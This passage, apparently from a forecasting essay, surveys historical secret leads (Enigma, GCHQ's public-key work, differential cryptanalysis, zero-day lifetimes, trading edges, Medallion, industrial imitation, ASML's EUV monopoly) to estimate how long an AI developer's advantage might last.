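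Britain kept the secret for almost thirty years after the war. Gustave Bertrand, a French officer who had worked with the Poles, described the codebreaking in a 1973 memoir, and most English-speaking readers learned of it a year later from Frederick Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*. By then 41 years had passed since Rejewski's discovery. Poland was the only country with the knowledge for just six years and seven months, and then chose to share it. Some of the intelligence leaked even during the war, when John Cairncross, a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park, passed decrypted German messages to Moscow. The codebreaking was used against Germany for about twelve years, until the surrender in May 1945. A forecaster could therefore record the Enigma advantage as lasting six, twelve or 41 years.

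### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The holders of the Enigma secret decided whom to tell. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept public-key cryptography secret, but outsiders rediscovered it by themselves. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange enciphered messages first had to share a secret key, and armies found it very hard to distribute all the keys they needed. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient gives out one key, which anyone can use to encipher a message, and keeps a different key for deciphering it.

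The GCHQ cryptographer James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, had assumed people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report. It proposed that a person receiving a call could hide the caller's speech by adding noise to the line, then subtract that noise, which only the recipient knew. One night Ellis wondered whether ordinary encipherment could work in a similar way, and within a few minutes he had proved that it could in principle. He wrote up the proof in January 1970 but left the search for a practical method to colleagues who knew more number theory.

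Clifford Cocks described one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends the product *N* to the other person, who turns a message *M* into the ciphertext

*C* = *M*^*N* mod *N*

which is the remainder after dividing *M*^*N* by *N*. Someone who knows *P* and *Q* can recover the message easily. An eavesdropper who has only *N* would first have to factorise it, which is extremely hard if the primes are large enough. Malcolm Williamson proposed another method two months later. He then devised a simpler scheme by which two people could agree on a key in the open, but did not write it up until August 1976.

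By then, academics were working on the same problem. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published a way of agreeing on keys that was almost identical to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the method now called RSA. Ellis considered Cocks's method a special case of RSA. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that the agency had invented the idea in parallel.

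GCHQ therefore had the general idea to itself for about six years and five months, and Cocks's method for three years and four months. Counting from the date of Williamson's report, it had his key agreement scheme to itself for only three months, though he had thought of it well before he wrote it up. GCHQ kept these discoveries secret for 21 to 28 years. Ellis explains that agencies normally release such secrets only when they can gain nothing more by keeping them. He wrote his history in 1987, and GCHQ waited another ten years to publish it. The release date is therefore weak evidence of when the advantage ended.

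Outsiders also went beyond GCHQ's work in 1977, when Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented a family of methods that, according to Ellis, nobody in the secret community had anticipated, although those methods turned out to be weak. GCHQ made little use of its lead. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, attributes this to a failure to foresee the technique's uses, including digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. People who get a new capability first may not recognise its most valuable use, and a small closed group has fewer chances to find it.

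### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, kept a discovery secret for much longer. Around 1974 an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became a US national standard in 1977 and then the most widely used civilian cipher. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design.

One of those reasons was an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker enciphers many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. The attack works because the secret key drops out of the comparison. Let ⊕ stand for an operation that compares two strings of bits and marks the places where they differ. For two inputs *a* and *b*, each combined with the same piece of key *k*,

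(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

An attacker who doesn't know *k* still knows how the inputs differ at that point. The next step of the cipher produces some differences more often than others, so the attacker can trace the likely ones through to the end and use them to recover the key.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the designers knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose DES's internal tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided not to publish its reasoning, because that would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and so weakened America's advantage over other countries. Coppersmith admits to strong opinions about DES, but other researchers had already worked out several of the design rules from the published cipher, which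 supports his account.

The first public sign of the technique came fourteen years later, in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to attack a Japanese cipher. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. That July, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) used it to break a version of DES with half the usual number of rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer.

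IBM and the NSA thus had the technique to themselves for 14 to 16 years. The NSA may have known it for longer, since Coppersmith dates only IBM's knowledge. In their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir report that Coppersmith told them about IBM's work just before the book went to press, after his team had kept quiet for 18 years.

For more than a decade no outsider published anything like the method, and then three separate groups reached at least part of it within about two years. This suggests that the hazard rate was low at first and rose as more academics took up the subject. A forecaster who estimated a constant hazard rate from the first ten years would have expected the advantage to last much longer than it did.

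Throughout that time, outsiders could also study a cipher built to resist the attack. Many of them suspected that IBM was silent because it had deliberately weakened the cipher, but it was hiding a strength. Customers who use a released AI model may likewise be unable to tell how its developer made it. The secret mattered less for DES than for weaker ciphers. Even after the technique became public, an attacker could break full DES only by getting the target machine to encipher about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

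| Secret | First known to the holder | First known to an outsider | Time alone | Time until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to read Enigma | December 1932 (Poland) | July 1939, when Poland told its allies | 6 years 7 months | About 41 years |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | Almost 28 years |
| Cocks's version of RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 24 years |
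| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988–1990 | 14–16 years | 18 years |

The fourth column is the relevant one for forecasting catch-up time. The last column shows how long a government or company might conceal what it has. Four famous secrets can't supply a base rate for either, partly because the table can't include secrets that were never disclosed.

### How long 207 secret software flaws lasted

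Undisclosed software flaws provide much better statistics, because there are many of them and outsiders often find the same ones. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not released a fix for, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Criminals, armies and intelligence agencies all use zero-days, and some stockpile them.

The best data on how long undisclosed software flaws last come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 1 March 2016, from a private research group they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. BUSBY held back another 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive.

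Ablon and Bogart checked what had happened to the flaw behind each exploit:

| Status in March 2016 | Number |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that its maker maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that its maker had abandoned | 13 |
| Outsiders had found and disclosed it | 75 |
| BUSBY had disclosed it | 8 |
| Programmers had removed it by chance while revising the code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

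To estimate how long flaws last, they used 127 cases with known starting dates, which were either still secret in maintained software or disclosed by outsiders. They treated the secret ones as censored rather than dropping them. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.5 years and half within about five, while a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The mean lifetime was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

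Ablon and Bogart had to extrapolate to get the mean, since so many of the flaws were still secret. They assumed a constant hazard, so the yearly rate is simply the inverse of the mean:

*h* = 1/6.9 ≈ 0.145, or about 14% a year

The chance that outsiders disclose a given flaw within twelve months is then 1 − e^(−0.145), or 13.5%. The ends of the confidence interval give hazards of 11% and 19% a year. The assumption fits the data fairly well. It predicts that a quarter of the flaws would be public after 2.0 years and three-quarters after 9.6 years, and the actual figures were 1.5 and 9.5 years. The somewhat faster start suggests that a few flaws were easy to find.

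### Why the same study also gives 5.7%

The study's best-known figure is much lower than the 14% hazard. Ablon and Bogart report that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. Both figures measure rediscovery, because the sample of 127 excludes flaws that ended in other ways, such as through revisions to the code. The difference probably comes from how the figures were calculated.

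A slide presentation by Ablon, also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, explains how the analysts calculated the lower figure. They divided the fourteen years into one-year intervals. During each interval, BUSBY added new flaws to its stockpile. At the end of each interval, the analysts counted the share that outsiders had disclosed, removed those flaws and carried the rest forward. The 5.7% is the median of these yearly shares.

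This method gives a low number for several reasons. Outsiders had less than twelve months to find flaws that joined the stockpile mid-year. The stockpile also included flaws that programmers had removed or whose status was uncertain, which made the disclosed share smaller. And the yearly shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so a few years with many disclosures could raise the average without moving the median. This last problem is obvious over shorter intervals. The median share is 0.87% for 90 days and zero for 30 days, because outsiders disclosed nothing in most months. Yet over the whole period they disclosed 75 of the 207 flaws, or 36%. RAND's figure for the whole period is 40%, which includes the eight that BUSBY disclosed.

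The 14% hazard is therefore the better base rate for rediscovery, but a flaw's useful life is shorter than 6.9 years because it can end in ways other than rediscovery. Researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart said that routine code changes had disabled most of their exploits. BUSBY's records don't support this, since they show 21 exploits ended by such changes and 75 by outsiders' disclosures, though code changes may also have ended some of the 24 uncertain cases.

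BUSBY may also have lost sole possession of some flaws earlier than the records show. A foreign intelligence agency that found one of them would probably have kept it secret too, and the flaw would still have counted as unknown. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that critics of government stockpiles worry most about this kind of rediscovery, which RAND could not measure. Secret rediscovery could be rarer than public rediscovery if rival agencies look for flaws in different places. Clary adds that the figures leave out theft. The Shadow Brokers had recently published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and one of the flaws they exposed made the WannaCry worm of 2017 possible.

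A group that keeps finding new flaws may not need any one of them to last. One team told RAND it preferred its flaws to last only about 18 months, so that customers would come back for new exploits. Once a researcher had found a suitable flaw, building a working exploit took a median of 22 days. The lifespan of a single flaw could therefore be a poor guide to how long a skilled group stays ahead.

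### Higher rates in browsers and phones

Another study from the same year, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found more rediscovery. It examined 2,679 flaws in four widely used pieces of software, whose makers had rated nearly all the flaws as high or critical in severity. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently.

| Software | Flaws | Found more than once |
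|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These figures are corrected. The team's earlier version counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged this in *What You See Is What You Get* and withdrew a claim that their rates applied to the NSA's stockpile.

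Herr and colleagues contrast their results with RAND's 5.7% and call the gap striking. The gap mostly disappears if we instead use the 13.5% a year implied by RAND's survival estimate, which falls within Herr and colleagues' range. But the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two groups tracked flaws for very different lengths of time. People stop reporting a flaw once a fix is public, so Herr and colleagues could detect a second discovery only between the first report and the fix. For some open-source projects, that window may be as short as a week. Even so, a second party had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month. If that pace had continued for a year, about 58% would have been found twice. The pace would probably have slowed as the easy flaws ran out, but the true yearly rate for such software could be well above 12.7%.

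Short observation periods and incomplete records can hide even famous rediscoveries. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google engineer and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the engineer, so Heartbleed does not count as a rediscovery in the data.

The samples also differ in ways that would produce different rates even if the methods were identical. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws they could turn into reliable exploits, and about 60% of these were in software whose code was not public. Herr and colleagues studied open-source software whose makers pay outsiders to report flaws. Many people were searching the same code, often with the same automated tools. BUSBY's rate is probably closer to what a secretive expert group should expect for its own discoveries, while the higher rates are probably closer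 to what happens when many people search in the same place.

### What AI changes

RAND's dataset ends in 2016 and that of Herr and colleagues in 2017, when people and conventional software searched for flaws. By 2026, AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview could search on their own. This is strong evidence that searching has become cheaper and faster, which should shorten the lives of existing flaws, especially when the software's makers have access to the models. However, it does not directly measure how long flaws now survive.

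AI could also make searchers more likely to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues observe that different parties often rediscover a flaw with similar or identical tools, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups' different techniques may partly explain why they seldom find the same flaws. If attackers and defenders all use a few similar models, a flaw that one finds will be easier for the others to find. The effect on stockpiles is less certain, because the same models could help a stockpile's owner replace lost flaws more quickly.

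Suppose that AI multiplies the rate of rediscovery by five, a figure invented for illustration. RAND's hazard of 14.5% a year would become 72.5%, and the mean life of a secret flaw would fall from 6.9 years to about 17 months. Half of all flaws would be public within a year. Applying the 6.9-year mean to flaws found today also requires an assumption, that AI has not changed the rate.

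## Trading edges in financial markets

A trading edge is a way of predicting prices well enough to earn more than the market normally pays for taking the same risk. Like a secret software flaw, it usually loses value once others know about it. It also shrinks with use, because each trade moves the price and removes some of the pricing error that made the trade profitable.

Many statistics show how trading advantages fade in financial markets. There is also the example of a fund that stayed ahead for more than thirty years while adopting and dropping many methods.

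### Why using an edge destroys it

Suppose a share is worth *g* dollars more than its price, and each share that anyone buys raises the price by *k* dollars. A trader who alone knows this buys *x* shares and, for simplicity, pays the final price for all of them. The profit is

*x*(*g* − *kx*)

The profit is greatest when the trader buys *x* = *g*/2*k* shares, which closes half the gap and earns *g*²/4*k*. Buying more reduces the profit, so the edge has a limited capacity, however much money the trader has.

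Now suppose that *n* traders know about the gap, and each buys the best amount given what the others buy. Each of them earns

*g*² / ((*n* + 1)²*k*)

With two traders, each makes 44% of what one would make alone. With nine, each makes 4%, for a combined 36%. Their predictions are just as accurate, but competition closes most of the price gap before anyone can profit from it.

### What happened to 97 published predictors

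McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured what happens to an edge when many outsiders learn of it. They collected 97 characteristics that 80 academic studies had linked to later stock returns. One was momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. For most characteristics, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. They compared the portfolios' returns over three periods.

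| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| From the end of the sample to publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% |

These averages are 31% and 55% below the original return. The paper's headline declines, 26% before publication and 58% after it, come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record.

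Part of the loss was never a real edge, because researchers publish patterns that look strong in their data, and some of that strength is luck that does not recur. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck and selective reporting, since a few traders may also have learned of the predictors before publication. The other 32 percentage points are therefore a lower limit on the effect of publication.

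McLean told Fortune (2012) that investors read the papers and trade on the strategies, which brings prices closer to what the shares are worth. Other findings support this account. After publication, investors traded the shares in these portfolios more and bet more heavily against the ones the strategies involved selling. Returns fell most for the strategies whose original returns were highest. Returns stayed higher for strategies that relied on volatile or rarely traded shares, which are riskier or more expensive to trade.

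The returns fell unevenly rather than halving at regular intervals. For two years after publication, they stayed near their level just before publication. They were 70% below the original level in the third year, 74% in the fourth and 35% in the fifth, and averaged 58% below it after that. McLean and Pontiff urge caution about the individual years, but their tests reject the idea that the returns disappeared entirely. The average predictor had lost half its return by the third year but still earned some return thirteen years after publication.

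These durations also start from the day the secret came out, so they measure how long an edge lasts after disclosure. A trader could have used the same pattern privately for decades before that. For AI, the closest equivalent is the period after rivals learn how a developer's model works, rather than the time they take to find out.

*Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns that falling returns don't prove that more investors have adopted a strategy, since changes in risk, trading costs or luck can produce the same pattern. McLean and Pontiff dealt with part of this problem by removing whatever affected all the predictors in a given month, and still found that returns fell 53% after publication.

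### Whether AI makes edges fade faster

The most striking estimate comes from Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, who put the half-life of a typical trading signal at 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. They use the constant-hazard formula and divide the hazard into two parts:

half-life = ln 2 / (*θ* + *δ*)

Here *θ* is the rate at which a signal fades without AI, and *δ* is the extra fading caused by many AI systems, trained on similar data, making the same trades. *θ* is set at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months when *δ* is zero. For a half-life of 18 months, *δ* has to be about 0.027, more than twice *θ*.

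But *δ* depends on assumptions about how many investors use AI and how similar their predictions are. Meng and Chen also tested the model on simulated portfolios, and they based *θ* on McLean and Pontiff's results, in which returns levelled off instead of continuing to halve. The 18-month figure is therefore a model result and can't serve as a base rate.

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether news headlines about 4,123 American companies were good or bad for the share price, then used real prices to simulate buying on good news and selling on bad. They measured performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return (usually minus the return on a safe investment) divided by how much the return varies. The ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months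 of 2024.

Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that the edge shrank as more investors used language models. But the biggest drop came before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so traders copying the strategy with GPT-4 can't have caused it. The first figure also covers only three months. Even small trading costs greatly reduced the profits. The strategy returned about 700% over the whole period before costs, but only a little over 300% with a cost of 0.05% for each purchase and resale.

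*Trading with the Devil* (2025) found a similar decline from early 2023 to early 2025 in strategies built on TimesFM, a Google model that forecasts sequences of numbers. Neither the publication of TimesFM nor that of its successor produced a sudden drop, so if publication sped up the decline, it did so gradually.

Some apparent AI edges may never have existed. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested AI trading agents before 598 company earnings announcements and after 409 price drops that followed bad news. The agents did no better than simple rules such as buying before every announcement. When Wang gave one model only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, it called the direction correctly for 59.2% of the announcements made before its training data ended but only 53.3% of later ones, apparently because it had memorized some of the earlier outcomes. In a test on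 old prices, an AI edge can therefore look large and then seem to vanish at the date the training data end.

### Shorter windows with the same profit

In high-frequency trading, where computers compete to react first, the advantage from each opportunity became much briefer but no less valuable. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied ES, a futures contract, and SPY, a fund, which both track the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their prices normally move together, but not from one millisecond to the next. When ES rises, a fast enough trader can sell it and buy SPY before SPY catches up.

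The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's summary of a 2015 paper. That 93% fall is equivalent to halving about every 19 months. Yet the opportunities stayed equally profitable, because the size of the gap depends on how far one price jumps before the other responds. Faster traders close the gap sooner, but the full gap is still available to whoever trades first.

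Later evidence from London shows how much money such tiny leads can involve. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used records that include failed attempts to trade, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. The data consisted of 2.2 billion messages to and from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

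Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in the shares of each of the largest companies. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. An average race was worth only half the smallest possible price change, but they estimate that races across the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, so even the leaders often lost to one another.

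Whether a shorter AI lead would also keep its value depends on how the holder gains from it. If being first wins a fixed prize *V*, such as data stolen through an unpatched flaw or a patent, the lead is worth *V* whether it lasts a week or a year. If the holder instead gains *v* a day, as when a model helps staff work faster, a lead of *T* days is worth *vT*, so halving the lead halves its value unless the model is also twice as useful.

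### Medallion and the stream of edges

The best-known exception to the rule that edges fade is the Medallion fund, which Jim Simons started in 1988 at his firm, Renaissance Technologies. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches... Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that the fund's returns before fees averaged 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and were never negative in any year. After fees, the average was about 40%, according to calculations in Bloomberg's *Jim Simons Reveals Clues to Medallion Fund's Unrivaled Run* (2019).

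Medallion's edge on each trade was tiny. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. If every bet had the same stake and paid even money, the expected profit per bet would be 1.5% of the stake. Over *N* independent bets, the expected total profit would be about 0.015√*N* standard deviations above zero. With 10,000 bets, that is 1.5 standard deviations, and the trader would lose money about 7% of the time. With a million bets, it is 15 standard deviations, and a loss is practically impossible. Medallion's trades were not fully independent, but the calculation shows how a small edge can produce steady profits.

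Simons's own explanation, in a talk at MIT, was that "we keep finding new things and throwing out old things," though parts of the strategy had lasted as long as two decades. The original version, which followed trends in commodity prices, was losing money after six months, and the firm rebuilt it completely.

The arithmetic of replacement is simple. If an organisation finds *r* new edges a year and each lasts 1/*h* years on average, it will have an average of *r*/*h* edges at any one time. If it finds them at random times, the chance of having none at a given moment is

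e^(−*r*/*h*)

A hypothetical firm that finds six trading edges a year, each lasting six months on average, has an average of three at once and none 5% of the time. If rivals cut the average life of an edge to three months, the firm has an average of 1.5 and none 22% of the time. If the firm also learns to find edges twice as fast, its average returns to three.

The forecast depends on whether we study the edge or the firm, just as it does with an AI model and its developer. The life of a single edge suggests that this firm's advantage will be gone within months, but the firm's record suggests that it will last for years.

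AI might also speed up the search for new edges. *AlphaAgent* (2025) compared standard trading signals for Chinese shares with signals that a language model had helped find. Over five years, the correlation between the standard signals and later returns fell from 0.022–0.036 to almost zero, while that of the new signals stayed around 0.02. This is weak evidence that the new signals would last once investors traded on them, because investors presumably had not yet started to.

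Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, puts more weight on secrecy and restraint. He told Whyte that Medallion's old ideas had lasted because its staff stayed, whereas at most hedge funds people leave and take ideas with them. Renaissance made it profitable for staff to stay, and also used non-disclosure agreements, non-compete contracts and lawsuits. Harvey also credited low trading costs and the firm's refusal to let the fund grow too large.

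The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. A developer that keeps making discoveries could stay ahead even if its researchers often left for rivals, but one that relies on old secrets could not. Medallion seems to have had both advantages, so we can't tell from its record which mattered more.

Harvey expected competitors to work out Medallion's methods eventually. Fortune's obituary of Simons (2024) records high returns through 2023, so this had not visibly happened by then. Medallion is therefore a censored case, with a minimum duration of 36 years.

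### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Even Medallion's edge worked only on a limited amount of money. Renaissance closed the fund to new outside money in 1993, had removed the remaining outside investors by 2005, and paid out profits to keep it at about $10 billion. The firm managed about $45 billion more in funds that were open to outsiders and used slower strategies, and their returns were much more ordinary. In 2018 Medallion gained 76%, while two of the others gained 8.5% and 3.2%. Institutional Investor reported another gap of 17 to 19 percentage points in early 2020. An AI developer faces a looser limit because it can run more copies of a model as long as it has enough chips and useful tasks.

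Trading edges are also rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A programmer who writes software with an unreleased model does not make the model worse at it, so forecasts based on trading records are probably too short for that kind of work. Trading records are a better guide when the holder uses AI to take something that only one party can have, such as the profit from a mispriced share.

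Medallion's record is also a poor guide to how long a typical leader lasts, because the fund is famous for having lasted. Suppose 5,000 funds each start with an edge and face a hazard of 20% a year of losing it. After 31 years, about ten of them would still have one:

5,000 × e^(−0.2 × 31) ≈ 10

Those ten would seem to have a special ability to last, although they had faced the same odds as all the others. Medallion's profits were too large and regular for luck to be a plausible explanation. But nobody picking a successful young fund in 1988 could have known that Medallion would be the one to last.

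## Industrial monopolies and the speed of imitation

A manufacturer can stay ahead for years after rivals hear about its product because they still have to learn how to make it, whereas anyone who hears about a mispriced share can buy it. In studies of ordinary industrial products, rivals usually took a few years to imitate them. The Dutch company ASML is an extreme case, as the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, including those that train AI models.

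Companies protect a technical lead in several ways, and each can fail.

| Protection | How it delays rivals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Rivals don't know what to copy | Staff leave and talk, or rivals buy the product and take it apart |
| Patents | Rivals need a licence or a different method | The patent itself publishes the idea, rivals invent around it, and it expires |
| Know-how | Written plans leave out what engineers learned by practice | Rivals hire the engineers or get enough practice themselves |
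| Scarce equipment | Rivals can't buy the machines or parts they need | Rivals buy them second-hand or build their own |
| Scale | Large volumes make each unit cheaper, so a small entrant loses money | The market grows enough for two producers, or a government covers the entrant's losses |

### Hearing about a product, understanding it and making it

A rival has to learn that a product exists or is on its way, then learn how it works, and then produce it. These steps can take very different amounts of time. The Soviet Union, for example, completed the first two steps quickly for the atomic bomb but did not complete the third until 1949.

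In a 1985 paper, the economist Edwin Mansfield measured the delays in the first two steps using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year after it was developed.

Using the information takes longer than getting it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how ideas spread, and found that the typical lag between companies was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are probably longer than Mansfield's partly because a company cites an idea only after it has done its own work with the idea and written that work up.

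### What copying costs

Mansfield had earlier studied the production step with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, and he describes the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The three collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. On average, legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long, counting from the start of applied research to the product's launch.

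Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not reveal. One weakness of the sample is that nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so the innovators themselves estimated what imitation would take.

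The 70% figure is a ratio, and turning it into a lead requires knowing when the rival starts. Suppose an innovator takes *T* years from decision to launch. A rival starts *s* years after that decision and needs a fraction *r* of the innovator's time. The innovator will have the market to itself for

*s* + *rT* − *T* years

Suppose a project takes five years and a rival can copy it in 70% of that time (*r* = 0.7). A rival that starts on launch day arrives 3.5 years later. A rival that starts 18 months after the decision to begin the project, when Mansfield's firms expected the news to be out, launches on the same day as the innovator. The early starter would probably need more than 70% of the time, because it would have no finished product to study. Still, the example shows why a leak about plans can matter as much as a leak of designs.

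Patents helped less than most people would expect. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. If the hazard was constant, that implies

*h* = −ln(0.4)/4 ≈ 0.23

or 23% a year, with a median of three years before the first imitation. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs, which rivals can otherwise analyse and reproduce cheaply, but only 7% for electronics and machinery. For about half the innovations, firms thought patents had delayed rivals by less than a few months. For about 15%, they put the delay at four years or more.

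Copying is seldom cheap. Scherer (2015) cites a survey in which duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half the original research budget in 86% of industries. A company copying a new airliner may have to spend as much money and time as the first company did.

### From 33 years to 3.4

Imitation became much faster during the twentieth century. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) examined 46 major new products in the United States and measured the time from each one's commercial launch until later competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute the change mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and partly to larger markets.

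The fall is equivalent to halving about every 23 years. Extending that trend to 2026 would give less than a year, but the trend may not have continued, and with 46 products spread over a century, the average for any one period rests on few cases. Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy, which is a reason to doubt that the trend applies to every technology.

A pioneer also keeps some of its advantage after a competitor enters. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* found that, in 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods, the second brand to enter needed more than two decades to eliminate the pioneer's lead in market share. The finding applies to brands that survived, so it leaves out pioneers that failed early. Customers' habits could likewise preserve an AI developer's revenue long after another company matches its model.

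### Why nobody else makes ASML's machines

Lithography machines print circuits on silicon with light, and a shorter wavelength allows finer circuits. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. They fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma that emits this light, and focus it with mirrors that take months to produce. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), each machine costs about $250 million, and the most advanced weigh 180 tons.

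ASML's rivals learned that EUV lithography was possible, and much about how it worked, at about the same time as ASML did. According to the newsletter writer Winston, three American national laboratories did the basic research in a programme costing about $250 million, which a group of companies led by Intel funded from 1997. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the research community is still international, although ASML has a monopoly on the machines.

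The delay came in production. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chips made with the technology did not go on sale until 2019. For several years in between, the light was too weak. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* reports that EUV sources did not pass 10 watts until 2013, when the Californian company Cymer hit the tin with a preliminary pulse before the main one. Factories still needed far more power than that. ASML bought Cymer the same year and paid for the rest of the work. By then it had also spent 20 years developing the optics with the German company Zeiss.

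ASML's size and experience now make it even harder to imitate. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers, more than 44,000 employees and €4.7 billion of research spending that year. A newcomer would have to match the machine and also find or create firms that can make its parts.

China also can't buy an EUV machine to use or dismantle. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a Chinese customer. 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a company list of 314 machines in operation worldwide, none of them in mainland China.

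ASML's monopoly is about seven years old if dated from the first commercial chips, or about 25 if dated from the 2001 prototype. Either way, the case is censored, because the monopoly has not ended. Like the Medallion fund, it is discussed because it lasted.

### How far China has got

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered the company's machines, using parts from older equipment. People familiar with the project told Reuters that it would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart and reassembling them while cameras recorded each desk. The project mainly lacked optics like those Zeiss makes.

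In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. Its 15 watts are close to what Cymer reached in 2013, six years before EUV was used to make commercial chips. But power is only one requirement, and the start-up's source may not be the best in China.

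China has moved faster with an older type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a layer of water to sharpen the image. A state-owned company began producing these in 2026 and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. Bank analysts quoted in the article warn that making a few machines is different from making ones that work reliably through thousands of production runs.

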